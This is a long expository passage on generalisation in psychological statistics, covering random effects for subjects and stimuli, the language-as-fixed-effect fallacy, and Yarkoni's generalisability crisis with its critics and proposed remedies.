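Most reports are also less complete than the imaginary one. A researcher may truthfully report choosing among four models with Akaike's criterion, but not mention, or even remember, thinking of those four after plotting the data. Roger White argues that even a fully informed reader would have some uncertainty, because scientists do not know exactly how reliable their own methods and instruments are. Predictive success can reduce that uncertainty if the test is hard enough for a bad method to fail.

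Held-out data from a different source can also reveal a problem that everyone involved has overlooked. Liem and colleagues could have documented every step of their analysis without learning that its prediction error would double on another scanner. Testing on a random tenth of the original scans would probably have confirmed the original error of four years.

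## What a significant result generalises over

Yarkoni complains that psychologists treat people as a sample but seldom treat stimuli as one, and his complaint is partly about statistical tests. If a test treats only the people as a sample, a significant result may hold only for the particular words, faces or stories used in the experiment.

### The Stroop task with and without subject effects

In the Stroop task, subjects name the ink colour of printed words. They take longer when the word names another colour, such as "green" in red ink, than when the word and the ink match. The simplest model of their response times is

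$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1X_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is subject i's time on trial j, and $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the word and the ink conflict and 0 if they match. β₀ is the average time on matching trials, β₁ is the Stroop effect and $e_{ij}$ is noise.

This model treats every trial as a separate piece of evidence. If 20 subjects complete 100 trials each, it has 2,000 independent observations. But conflicting words slow some people down more than others, and 100 trials from one person reveal only that person's Stroop effect. A second model allows for these differences:

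$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1X_{ij}+u_{0i}+u_{1i}X_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

Here $u_{0i}$ is how much slower or faster subject i is than the average person on matching trials, and $u_{1i}$ is how much larger or smaller than average that subject's Stroop effect is. The researcher assumes that both are normally distributed in the population and estimates their variances, called variance components.

Yarkoni simulated 20 Stroop experiments, each with 20 new subjects from the same population, and fitted both models. The estimated Stroop effect varied between experiments by much more than the first model's intervals implied. The second model's intervals were wider and matched the real uncertainty. Running more trials would have narrowed the first model's intervals further without fixing the problem, because with 20 subjects the variance of the estimated effect cannot fall below the variance of $u_{1i}$ divided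 by 20.

The second model treats subjects as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger population that the conclusion covers. It treats the two conditions, matching and conflicting, as a fixed effect because the conclusion covers only those two. The first model would be enough for a claim about the 20 people who took part, but researchers run Stroop experiments to learn about a wider population. Even the paired t-test, which uses one difference score per subject, treats subjects as random.

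### Words are a sample too

The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman warned in 1964 that the same reasoning applies to words. He wrote that many studies of verbal behaviour "have little scientific point" if their conclusions cover only the words in the experiment (quoted in Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*). Herbert Clark made the argument famous in 1973 and named the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Later writers speak of stimuli, since the argument applies equally to faces, photographs and stories.

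Westfall and colleagues illustrate the fallacy with two possible titles for the same paper. One says that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The other says that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but it needs an analysis that treats the nouns and verbs as samples.

### Ten nouns and ten verbs

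Suppose n subjects each respond to the same m nouns and m verbs, and the researcher compares the average response to the two categories. The variance of that difference is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{SC}}{n}+\frac{2\sigma^2_{stim}}{m}+\frac{2\sigma^2_e}{nm}$$

The first variance, $\sigma^2_{SC}$, measures how much the true noun–verb difference varies between subjects. The second, $\sigma^2_{stim}$, measures how much words within a category differ in the responses they usually produce, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining noise in single responses. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) analyses 15 designs, and the formula follows from one of them.

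The usual test averages each subject's responses to the nouns and to the verbs, then runs a paired t-test on the difference between the two averages. Its standard error depends on how much that difference varies across subjects. If "desk" produces a strong response in everyone, it raises every subject's noun average by the same amount and does not add to this variation, so the test leaves out the middle term.

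Suppose the three variances are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, with ten words in each category and no real difference between nouns and verbs in general. At n = 50, the three terms are 0.002, 0.020 and 0.004. They sum to the correct variance, 0.026, but the t-test omits the second term and uses 0.006. With the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, it gives a significant difference about 35% of the time instead of 5%.

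| Subjects | Standard error ignoring stimuli | Correct standard error | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.187 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.161 | 35% |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.147 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.142 | 81% |

More subjects make the problem worse because they shrink the first and last terms but leave the stimulus term unchanged. Ten nouns and ten verbs will nearly always differ a little, even if nouns and verbs in general do not, and a study with enough subjects will estimate that difference precisely enough to detect it. The t-test is correct as a test of these 20 words, but it is a mistake to restate its result as a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

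A replication that reuses the original stimuli can repeat the original false positive. Suppose the study with 50 subjects produces a false positive, and another laboratory repeats it with 50 new subjects and the same 20 words. The second study will find a significant difference in the same direction about 60% of the time. With 20 new words, this would fall to 17%, and with new words and a correct test, to 2.5%. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use new stimuli, and often more of them.

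Adding stimuli to the original study helps too. With 100 words in each category, the false-positive rate falls to 15% for 50 subjects, although it is still 64% for 1,000. A more thorough solution is to give every subject different words. The stimulus term then becomes $2\sigma^2_{stim}/(nm)$ and the ordinary t-test is correct. With 50 subjects, the true standard error falls from 0.161 to 0.08. Subjects do no extra work, but the researcher has to find 500 nouns and 500 verbs.

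### Tests that allow for both samples

Before computers could fit large models easily, psycholinguists ran two analyses. One averaged over words and compared subjects, giving a statistic called F₁. The other averaged over subjects and compared words, giving F₂. For two conditions, each F is the squared difference divided by an estimate of its variance. Clark recommended combining them into

$$\min F'=\frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}$$

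which has the effect of adding the two variances. In the example with 50 subjects these are 0.006 and 0.024, and their sum of 0.030 is slightly more than the correct 0.026 because it counts the residual noise twice. The combined test is therefore somewhat cautious. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that it was very conservative when words differed little or when subjects showed similar effects. They also found that F₁ or F₂ alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

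Many psycholinguists instead accepted a result if F₁ and F₂ were both significant, but this does not keep the false-positive rate at 5%. If the subject and stimulus terms are equally large and residual noise is negligible, each analysis leaves out half of the variance. In a large study, both will then be significant about 17% of the time when there is no true effect.

Baguley (2012), in *Stimuli as fixed effect fallacy*, points out that each separate analysis averages over the other factor and so discards the variation around those averages. A mixed model, which contains both fixed and random effects, can use the individual responses and estimate the subject and stimulus variances together. In 2008, Baayen and colleagues showed psycholinguists how to fit one. Judd, Westfall and Kenny brought the method to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012),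 where they reanalysed several well-known data sets, including one from Bem's studies of paranormal phenomena.

A mixed model solves the problem only if the researcher includes the terms that matter. In the Stroop experiment, for example, a model with $u_{0i}$ but without $u_{1i}$ would allow for slow and fast subjects but would still give too narrow an interval. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recommend including every random effect that the design justifies. But the resulting model often has too many parameters for the software to estimate, so researchers have to decide which to drop.

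A small set of stimuli also limits what a correct analysis can detect. Even with unlimited subjects, the noun and verb study would only be comparing ten exactly measured nouns with ten exactly measured verbs, and would have about a 27% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 between the categories. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets for them to judge. With a single stimulus in each category, no analysis can separate the effect of the category from that of the stimulus, and the same is true of anything else that never varies within a study.

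### Brain imaging

Westfall and colleagues measured the consequences in fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They mainly used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. In one task, 111 subjects saw the same three geometric shapes and 20 faces, ten angry and ten fearful. They analysed the responses of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, once with only subjects as a random effect and once with stimuli as well. They summarised each comparison by z, the estimated difference divided by its uncertainty.

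| Comparison in the amygdala | z, subjects random | z, subjects and stimuli random |
|---|---|---|
| Faces against shapes | 26 | 2.8 |
| Angry against fearful faces | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The estimated responses hardly changed, but the uncertainty around them grew. When the researchers extended the analysis to 100 regions covering the brain, with a threshold of z = 3, the number of regions that distinguished faces from shapes fell from 59 to 2, and the number that distinguished angry from fearful faces fell from 27 to none.

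One of the regions that dropped out was the fusiform face area, which is known for its response to faces and had the largest z in the standard analysis, at 31. Its response varied widely from one face to another, so 20 faces gave only an imprecise estimate of its response to faces in general. The lower z means that these faces are too few to establish that general response on their own. It does not show that the region doesn't respond to faces, and studies with other faces can add to the evidence.

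Some features of the data probably exaggerate the drop, but they don't come close to explaining a fall of 89%. Three shapes are very few, and in many of these data sets every subject saw the stimuli in the same order, so the model counts any effect of order as an effect of the stimuli. In simulations without any stimulus variation, the new model still lowered z by about 18% with 16 stimuli, but this bias disappeared with 32.

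Another task in the same collection gives better evidence that the number of stimuli matters. Nearly all subjects heard the same six stories, but the arithmetic problems came from a set of more than 7,000. Including stimuli as a random effect lowered the average z by 45% for the stories and by only 4% for the arithmetic. The reduction was also small, about 17%, in a separate study where each of 11 subjects saw 60 of 120 pictures.

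Westfall and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen fMRI experiments and judged that 63 should have treated stimuli as random. They knew of no earlier fMRI study that had treated both subjects and stimuli this way in its main analysis. The count of 63 doesn't show how many experiments reached a false conclusion, because that depends on how much the stimuli varied in each one.

### Implicit attitudes

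In *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks*, Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016) studied three social psychology tests that infer attitudes from quick responses. One was the Implicit Association Test, which measures whether people sort words and faces faster when, for example, white faces and good words share a key than when black faces and good words do. The other two briefly show a face or word and measure how it affects the next judgement. Volunteers on a public website had taken each test on race, politics and self-esteem, giving nine data sets with an average of 3,206 people each.

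The traditional analysis gave a larger test statistic than the mixed model in all nine cases, by about 60% on average (95% interval 11% to 109%). The stimuli accounted for very little of the variation. In the Implicit Association Test, for example, differences between stimuli in the size of the effect made up at most 0.04% of the total variance. These differences still mattered because most of the tests used only 10 to 28 stimuli, while having thousands of subjects had almost eliminated the other sources of error.

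Some findings remained significant after the correction, since a 60% inflation matters most for results near the significance threshold. The Implicit Association Test for race still had a t-statistic of 31, which no reasonable adjustment would make insignificant. But in the evaluative priming task, where subjects classify words as good or bad after seeing a face, the mixed model gave a t of only 0.99 for race.

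### Stimuli that researchers choose

The main difficulty with all these corrections is that they assume a random sample of stimuli, whereas researchers usually pick their stimuli by hand. *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability* (2022), a commentary on Yarkoni's article, argues that in many common designs the variation between stimuli is systematic, so random effects are neither appropriate nor sufficient for general conclusions. For instance, a researcher might choose ten photographs of actors who are unmistakably angry. The differences among those ten photographs, however they are modelled, reveal little about how people respond to a colleague's half-hidden anger in a meeting.

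Westfall and colleagues answer part of this objection in advance. They call stimuli random if others would have served the researcher's purpose just as well, even if nobody picked them haphazardly. Single-digit numbers would not count as random in a study that used all ten, because there are no others. Wolsiefer and colleagues add that psychologists' subjects are rarely a random sample either. They say that for both stimuli and subjects, the model supports conclusions about other samples that researchers obtain in similarly convenient ways.

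For the ten photographs, a random-effects model estimates how much the result would change if the researcher chose ten more from the same source by the same rules. If the result is too uncertain to generalise even to those, the study gives little support to a claim about angry faces in general. If it does generalise to them, the wider claim still needs a separate argument that the chosen faces resemble other angry faces in the ways that affect the result.

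Careful selection can also make the random-effects model too pessimistic. Raaijmakers and colleagues, whose argument Schuurman (2011) summarises, objected that researchers often match their words or counterbalance them. Matching means choosing, for example, nouns and verbs that are equally common and equally long, so that the two sets are more alike than random sets would be. Counterbalancing means using each word in both conditions with different subjects, so that a word that is easy for everyone helps both conditions equally. Raaijmakers and colleagues concluded that the subject analysis is enough if the researcher has done this carefully. That conclusion is too strong for counterbalancing, which still leaves any differences in how strongly the condition affects each word.

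In *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) tested the effects of word selection. They used data on 1,081 one-syllable words, each of which about 30 people had tried to identify against a background of other voices. They then imitated a common type of experiment by comparing 50 words that score low on some property with 50 that score high, while matching the two sets on other properties.

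When they chose the words already knowing the results, they could make each of three properties appear to help or to hinder recognition, even with the matching in place. A random-effects model offers little protection against this, because it estimates the variation among stimuli only from those the researcher kept. Few psychologists know the results in advance, but many have pilot data or a good sense of which items will "work".

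The results were different when a computer selected 5,000 matched pairs of word sets without using the recognition data. More frequent words were significantly easier to recognise in 73% of the runs, and words with many similar-sounding competitors were significantly harder in 54%. Both effects were clear in the full set of words, so the method often missed real effects. The third property, the clustering coefficient, measures how many of a word's competitors also sound like one another. Earlier experiments of this type had reported that it makes words harder to recognise, but it had no detectable effect in the full set. Its effect was significant in only 105 runs, 41 in one direction and 64 in the other. A test with a true error rate of 5% would have produced about 250, which supports the view that blind matching makes a test cautious.

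Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, questions the goal of generalising to unchosen stimuli. Simonsohn argues that researchers should choose stimuli to make sure that an effect occurs for the reason they propose, and should look at the result for each stimulus before trusting the average. One published study used 20 pairs of stories to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. A mixed model gave a clear average effect (p < 0.001), but only 11 of the pairs showed a significant effect individually. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to reveal the deliberate act to get him help rather than to punish wrongdoing.

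No random effect would have corrected for that story's ambiguity, so Simonsohn's advice to inspect individual stimuli is sound. Researchers can also follow it when using a mixed model, because the model estimates a separate effect for each stimulus. Westfall and colleagues noticed from these estimates that black faces seemed to produce larger amygdala responses than white faces, and said this idea needed testing on new data.

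Simonsohn also suggests that five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many situations. That may be true for finding a confound, but ten nouns and ten verbs were far too few to show reliably that the two categories differed by 0.2. To draw a conclusion about a whole category, a researcher needs enough stimuli to estimate how much its members vary.

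## The argument for a generalisability crisis

Psychology experiments usually hold more than their stimuli constant. Most also use one task, one set of instructions, one laboratory and one measure of the outcome. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni extends the argument about stimuli to all of these and concludes that the statistics in psychology papers often don't support the written claims based on them.

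Yarkoni contrasts a fast and a slow way of generalising. Suppose people who have just read words about cleanliness judge a set of stories about wrongdoing less harshly than people who have read neutral words. A fast generaliser concludes that cleanliness makes moral judgements less severe, and believes this until someone finds an exception. A slow generaliser assumes that the effect holds only for very similar words, stories and people until further studies show that it extends to others. Yarkoni thinks that the fast approach is a good way to come up with ideas but a bad way to decide what is known, and that psychologists routinely use it for both.

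### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A statistical result supports a verbal claim only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations.
2. Psychologists' claims cover many stimuli, tasks, research sites and sets of instructions besides the ones they used.
3. The usual statistical model lets an effect vary between subjects but sets its variance from all these other sources to zero.
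4. In reality, effects vary a good deal with these other features.

If all four are true, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for the claims researchers make. A significant result can then be strong evidence about one experiment but weak evidence for the general statement in the paper's title.

It is less clear how many papers have this problem. In an early version of his abstract, Yarkoni wrote that "most" inferential tests in psychology fail to meet the condition in the first premise, but he changed this to "many" in the published version and gave no count in either. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who agrees with nearly all of Yarkoni's argument, quotes the early version in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*.

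Gelman expresses the statistical part of the argument by giving every possible study j its own effect, $b_j$, which is what the study would find with an unlimited number of subjects. In the simplest case, this effect is the sum of an average and several deviations:

$$b_j=\beta+u_{stimuli}+u_{task}+u_{site}+u_{instructions}$$

Here β is the average effect across all the people, stimuli, tasks and settings to which the claim is supposed to apply (the universe of intended generalisation). Each u is the amount by which one feature of this study raises or lowers the effect. A researcher who reports a single study's effect as an estimate of β, with an interval that reflects only differences between subjects, treats every u as zero.

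Hardly anyone disputes that the usual model sets these variances to zero, but doing so can be a reasonable judgement. In some studies of basic vision and hearing, researchers treat even the subjects as fixed. They test a handful of people, sometimes including themselves, because they expect all healthy eyes and ears to work in much the same way. The serious disagreements are about how broad psychologists' claims are, how closely a test has to match a claim, and how much effects vary.

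### One video at 31 sites

Yarkoni's main example is verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported it in 1990, and in 2014 Alogna and colleagues published a replication with more than 2,000 participants at 31 sites. Participants watched a video of a robbery. Some then described the robber while others did an unrelated task, and everyone tried to pick the robber out of a set of photographs. Those who had described the robber did worse on average, so the replication looked like a success.

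But everyone had watched the same video of the same robber, so the sites provided plenty of information about how the effect varies between people and laboratories but none about how it varies between faces. If this robber's face was unusually hard to put into words, describing it might have impaired recognition more than describing most faces would.

Yarkoni reanalysed the data to see how uncertain the estimate of the general effect would be if the effect varied from one video to another. Nobody can estimate that variance from a study with a single video, so Yarkoni had to assume values for it.

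With an assumed stimulus variance of 0.05, the 95% interval for the effect includes negative values, so describing a face might on average help people recognise it. With a variance of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.8 to 0.91. (If 0.5 were the variance of the effect, the interval would extend about 1.4 on either side of the estimate, so the model may define the variance on a different scale.) Yarkoni concluded that the study provides little information about verbal overshadowing in general under very conservative assumptions, and essentially none under more realistic ones.

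It is hard to establish whether 0.05 is conservative. The natural comparison is the variance between sites, which can be estimated from the data and was 0.075. All the sites followed one protocol with the same materials, so it seems plausible that a video with a different robber, camera angle and length would change the result more than a different university did. The figure of 0.05 also covers only the video, and excludes variance from the wording of the instructions and the choice of photographs.

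However, the comparison is fair only if both variances measure how much the effect of describing the face varies. Participants at one site may recognise faces better than those at another, whether or not they have described them. Videos can differ in the same way, since a distinctive face is easier to recognise in both conditions. These differences do not make the effect less certain. Stimuli also matter much less in some areas than in others, and in the Implicit Association Test they accounted for very little of the variation. So 0.05 is a reasonable guess for verbal overshadowing, but nothing in the data supports 0.5, which is nearly seven times the variance between sites.

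The weakness of the design does not depend on either number. Differences between sites partly average out over 31 sites, but the peculiarities of a single video don't average out at all. If the effect varied as much between videos as between sites, the one video would add 31 times as much to the variance of the estimate as all the sites together. The researchers could have divided the same participants among 20 videos and estimated the variation between videos, which Yarkoni had to assume.

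### When a successful replication is not enough

A replication that keeps the original materials estimates the same sum as the original study, the average effect plus those materials' deviations from it. With enough participants, it can estimate that sum very precisely but cannot show how much of it is the average effect.

Suppose the average effect over all videos and the deviation of any one video from that average are each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An enormous study finds that the effect for one video is exactly 1. There is still a 24% chance that the average effect over all videos is negative, and repeating the study with the same video will not reduce it. If ten videos had an average effect of 1, the chance would be about 0.1%.

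Yarkoni therefore objects to some of the field's efforts to replicate its most influential studies. When the original data never supported the general claim, a successful replication can make matters worse, because researchers tend to treat it as confirmation of the claim. Yarkoni wants them to be willing to reject such claims on logical and statistical grounds, without rerunning the experiment. Gelman would say, a little more carefully, that researchers should reject the idea that the data are strong evidence for the claim, which may still be true.

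Replication is still useful. Gelman observes that every replication changes something, if only the participants and the date, and so tests whether the result holds despite those changes. Alogna and colleagues produced good evidence that the result for this video does not depend on one laboratory, and anyone who wants to generalise further has to establish at least that much. Gelman even thinks Yarkoni's slow approach can be too generous, since a result may not hold in the setting where a researcher observed it. For example, three sixes in ten rolls of a die are not a good reason to think that the die favours sixes, because a fair die would produce three or more about 22% of the time.

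Variation between stimuli also makes failed replications harder to interpret. If a second team uses a new video and finds no effect, the original result may have been a false positive, or the effect may be smaller for the new video. Researchers can't tell which without some idea of how much the effect usually varies between videos.

### Does a test have to match the claim?

In the commentary *There is no generalizability crisis*, Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject the requirement that a claim and a statistic refer to the same observations. They argue that scientists have two established ways to assess how general a claim is, falsification and confirmation, and that Yarkoni wrongly dismisses both.

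The falsificationist view comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this view, a researcher first proposes that cleanliness softens moral judgements, then deduces a prediction from this claim and tests it in an experiment on a few words and stories. The claim is provisional, and everyone expects it to need exceptions later. Because the data are used to test the claim and not to infer it, they do not have to be a representative sample of everything it covers.

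Yarkoni replied in 2020 that researchers who use inferential statistics cannot avoid induction, since a significance test is itself an inference from a sample to a population. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a falsificationist might use the test only to decide whether the prediction held for people and materials like those in the study, and leave the wider claim as a conjecture.

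Another problem with the objection is that such a test is too easy to pass. Popper thought that passing a test supports a theory only if the theory would probably have failed the test had it been false. Suppose that describing a face has no effect on average, but helps with some faces and hinders with others. A very large study with one video will then find a significant effect in the predicted direction almost half the time, so by Popper's standard the result provides little support for the claim.

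Lakens accepts that leaving out an important source of variation makes a test less severe, and thinks each field has to judge which sources are important. This brings his view closer to Yarkoni's than the titles of their papers suggest. Yarkoni asks whether the sample of stimuli is large enough to represent the stimuli the claim covers, while a falsificationist asks whether the claim could easily have survived the test by luck. For the robbery video, both answers depend on how much the effect varies between faces.

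The commentary's other main objection is that nobody can define the full set of possible operationalisations, the concrete tasks or measures that stand in for an abstract concept. For example, picking a robber out of photographs stands in for memory for faces. There is no list of all the ways to measure memory, so no statistical model can treat the chosen task as a random draw from that list. Lakens and colleagues add that a concept like memory is more than the tasks researchers use to measure it.

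This is a good reason not to expect a formula that certifies a claim as general, and a model with a random effect for everything that might matter would leave so much uncertainty that nobody could learn from it. But researchers do not need a complete list of videos to see that one is too few. In 1956 the statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey compared scientific inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. Statistics supports the span from the data to the island, and knowledge of the subject has to support the rest. In these terms, Yarkoni complains that psychologists build a very short statistical span and write as if it reached the far bank. Adding videos would lengthen that span, although researchers would still need some judgement to get all the way across.

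### How broad are psychologists' claims?

Michael Gilead raises another objection in a commentary on different kinds of psychological explanation. He argues that psychologists often do not intend to make such broad claims, so generality is the wrong standard for much of their research.

Douglas Mook made a well-known argument of this kind in 1983. One of his examples is Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys could choose between a wire artificial mother that provided milk and a cloth one that didn't. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. This result matters because it contradicts the theory that infants become attached to their mothers only because their mothers feed them. One clear counterexample is enough to do that, so the result doesn't need to generalise to other monkeys with artificial mothers.

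Gilead's point limits Yarkoni's argument. If Alogna and colleagues wanted to show only that describing a face can impair recognition, their single video may well be enough. It is not enough to support advice to the police about interviewing witnesses, because witnesses see all kinds of faces. Researchers who have shown only that an effect can occur should not present it as typical.

Psychologists might reply that readers already understand "Describing a face impairs recognition" as shorthand for "it did so in our study", particularly in a title, where journals encourage authors to be brief. The sentence is a generic, meaning a general statement without a word such as "some" or "most". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how people interpret generics.

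The researchers took 18 conclusions from recent articles, nine in psychology and nine in biomedicine, and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in those two fields. Each participant saw one version of every conclusion and rated how widely it applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They also collected 100 responses from two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

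Averaged over all the groups, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than the generics, and the hedged versions 0.30 lower. Psychologists were more cautious than laypeople, rating the generics 0.32 points lower, but they also distinguished more sharply between generics and past-tense statements. If psychologists treated generics as shorthand for results about one study, the wording should have mattered less to them. The chatbots rated the generics higher than did any of the human groups that differed reliably from laypeople. This matters because many people now use chatbots to summarise research.

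When Peters and colleagues asked which wording best reports a significant finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. But Peters and colleagues also cite earlier surveys of published papers, which found that many scientists use generics even when their samples are small and unrepresentative. Researchers therefore seem to write more broadly than they think is appropriate, which supports Yarkoni's premise that their claims are too broad.

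The support is partial, though. The rating scale concerned only people, the one factor that psychologists already treat as a sample. It did not measure whether readers think a conclusion extends to other stimuli, tasks or instructions. The ratings may also mix up how broad a sentence sounds with how far readers believe the finding would generalise. The analysis has a limitation of the kind Yarkoni describes, because it allowed some conclusions to receive higher ratings than others but did not allow the effect of wording to vary between conclusions. With only 18 conclusions, the stated uncertainty about that effect may be too small.

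### Noise to average out, or something to explain?

Several commentators accept that effects vary but disagree with Yarkoni about what the variation means. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) argues that generality comes from a theory of what different situations have in common, and that observing the same effect in many settings cannot replace such a theory. Psychology faces a particular difficulty because people behave differently once they know more, so a regularity that has held in every setting tested may disappear when people learn about it. The commentary therefore recommends theories of how people create and use new ways of representing their surroundings.

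The example of Kepler's law supports part of this, since Newton trusted the law at new distances because of a theory, not a larger sample of planets. Psychologists might similarly develop a theory of verbal overshadowing in which describing a face impairs recognition when the face has no easily named features. They could then predict which videos should show a large effect, and part of what Yarkoni counts as uncertainty would become a prediction.

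But someone still has to test the theory on faces that differ in the relevant way, and a study with one face cannot do that. Researchers who want to explain an effect therefore need variation in their materials just as much as those who want to average over that variation.

*A crisis of generalizability or a crisis of constructs?* (2022) attributes the problem to how psychologists measure constructs, which are abstract qualities such as anxiety or memory. On this view, psychologists want constructs that remain the same across different measures, and should spend more time describing and measuring them in many ways before trying to explain or predict anything.

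This affects how to interpret a large variance between tasks. Suppose two tests of self-control give opposite results. A random-effects model would treat both as samples of a single effect and report an average near zero with a wide interval. If the tests measure two different abilities, that average describes neither of them, and adding more tests will not help. Yarkoni's argument depends on the universe in a claim being coherent enough to have a meaningful average. The measurement critique adds a reason to doubt this in some cases, which widens the gap between verbal claims and statistics beyond what Yarkoni's variances alone suggest.

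Braver and Braver (2022), in *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis*, welcome the attention to the problem but think Yarkoni is too pessimistic. They point to tools researchers can already use in small steps, including meta-analysis. A researcher with one video can publish a modest result, and later studies with other videos can add to it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks each study must establish its general claim alone. But it works only if the later studies change the materials, since a meta-analysis of the 31 sites would still contain only one video.

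Medaglia and Fernandez (2022), in *The “Crisis” Crisis in psychology*, call the habit of attaching the word "crisis" to every difficulty in psychology "insidious", because it can distract researchers from practical improvements. They still consider Yarkoni's central thesis, that there is a gap between verbal claims and quantitative evidence, valuable. Yarkoni's argument about the robbery video does not depend on the word "crisis". Their complaint has some force, however, because Yarkoni shows how an inference can fail but does not measure how often published inferences do.

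### The same worry in the 1970s

Social psychologists had a similar debate during the crisis of confidence from the 1960s to the end of the 1970s. In *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises*, Lakens compares that crisis with the present one. Silverman, a critic at the time, noted that the field's findings were of little use to people planning social policy. He thought this was because the methods produced data that did not generalise to people in their natural circumstances. The usual explanation was that psychologists had studied the wrong topics, but Silverman thought the topics were fine.

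Many of the complaints were about participants. McGuire wrote that psychologists had almost grown used to the embarrassment of relying on college students, and thought this was more worrying in social psychology than in research on perception or learning. This is an early version of the point that variation matters more in some fields than in others. Helmreich worried that experimenters usually studied their subjects for an hour or two at most, but drew conclusions about how people behave over months or years.

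The most popular remedy was to move research out of the laboratory, and McGuire predicted that psychologists would soon put their ingenuity into field experiments. Early counts showed no increase in field studies between 1961 and 1970, and according to Lakens the hoped-for growth has not happened since. More field studies might not have solved the problem anyway, since a study in one factory is still limited to a single site. Dipboye and Flanagan compared published field studies with laboratory experiments and found that both covered a narrow range of people, settings and behaviour.

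The older critics mostly argued that experiments were artificial and that students were unusual subjects. Clark's paper on treating words as a sample appeared in 1973, in the middle of their debate, but its audience was mainly psycholinguists. Yarkoni combines the critics' argument with Clark's, turning the general worry that findings depend on circumstances into a specific one about variances that a model leaves out. Researchers can estimate some of those variances if they use varied materials.

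Lakens gives a practical explanation for why the worry returned. A researcher working alone can preregister a study or correct a statistical test, and reviewers can insist on these steps. But testing an effect across many contexts takes more money and people than most laboratories have. Lakens is therefore encouraged by large collaborations such as the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that runs studies in many countries. Such projects help most with varying the participants and locations, but researchers have to plan separately to vary the materials, as the robbery video showed.

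Although Lakens rejected Yarkoni's diagnosis of a crisis, the 2025 review supports the view that researchers still tend to overgeneralise. The remaining disagreement is more about the cause of this tendency and the philosophy of science behind it than about whether their claims are too broad.

### What Yarkoni recommends

Yarkoni first considers the option of giving up. If an effect varies so much that no affordable study could support a general claim about it, a researcher may reasonably decide to work on something else. Lakens treats this as a sign that the inductive approach has failed. Giving up in such cases seems more like good sense about which questions are worth the money, although it would be a drastic policy for a whole field.

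Researchers can also keep their question and drop the inferential statistics. Yarkoni defends qualitative work, which relies on careful description and verbal reasoning. If the step from one video to faces in general depends on the researcher's judgement, an explicit defence of that judgement is more informative than a p-value that has no bearing on it, and it gives readers reasons they can disagree with. Qualitative researchers can still generalise too far from a few cases, but they are less able to obscure this with a precise number.

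The simplest recommendation for researchers who continue with quantitative work is to claim less. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed in 2017 that every empirical paper should include a statement of the limits on its generality, specifying the people, materials and procedures for which the authors expect the result to hold. Lakens supports this mainly because a claim with stated limits is easier to prove wrong, so both sides can agree on it without settling their argument about induction.

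However, narrower wording may not be enough to stop readers from overgeneralising. In the experiment by Peters and colleagues, laypeople rated past-tense conclusions as considerably more general than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. "Participants who described the robber recognised him less often" is more accurate than "describing a face impairs recognition", but some readers will draw the same conclusion from both. A statement that the study used only one video, with an explanation of why that matters, would be harder to misread.

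Yarkoni also wants psychologists to take descriptive research more seriously and to report how much effects vary as a finding in its own right. To do this, researchers would deliberately build variation into their studies and include more of its sources in their models. In the verbal overshadowing study, they would have reported the spread of effects across videos as prominently as the average. He further suggests judging some research by how well it predicts in practice, which changes the goal from explaining behaviour to forecasting it.

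The recommendation to make riskier predictions comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who complained in the 1970s that theories in the softer parts of psychology come and go "more as a function of baffled boredom than anything else". Meehl had argued in 1967 that psychologists' tests of their theories become easier to pass as their methods improve. Psychologists usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups almost never have exactly the same average, so a large enough study will find a significant difference, and a worthless theory will have predicted its direction correctly about half the time. Physicists more often predict a particular value, so more precise measurement makes their tests harder to pass.

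Yarkoni doubts that researchers in much of psychology can make risky predictions, because most findings have several plausible explanations and few theories are exact enough to predict a number. Lakens replies that a prediction can be risky without being numerical. A theory might predict that an effect will appear under one set of conditions but not another, and few rival explanations would predict the same pattern.

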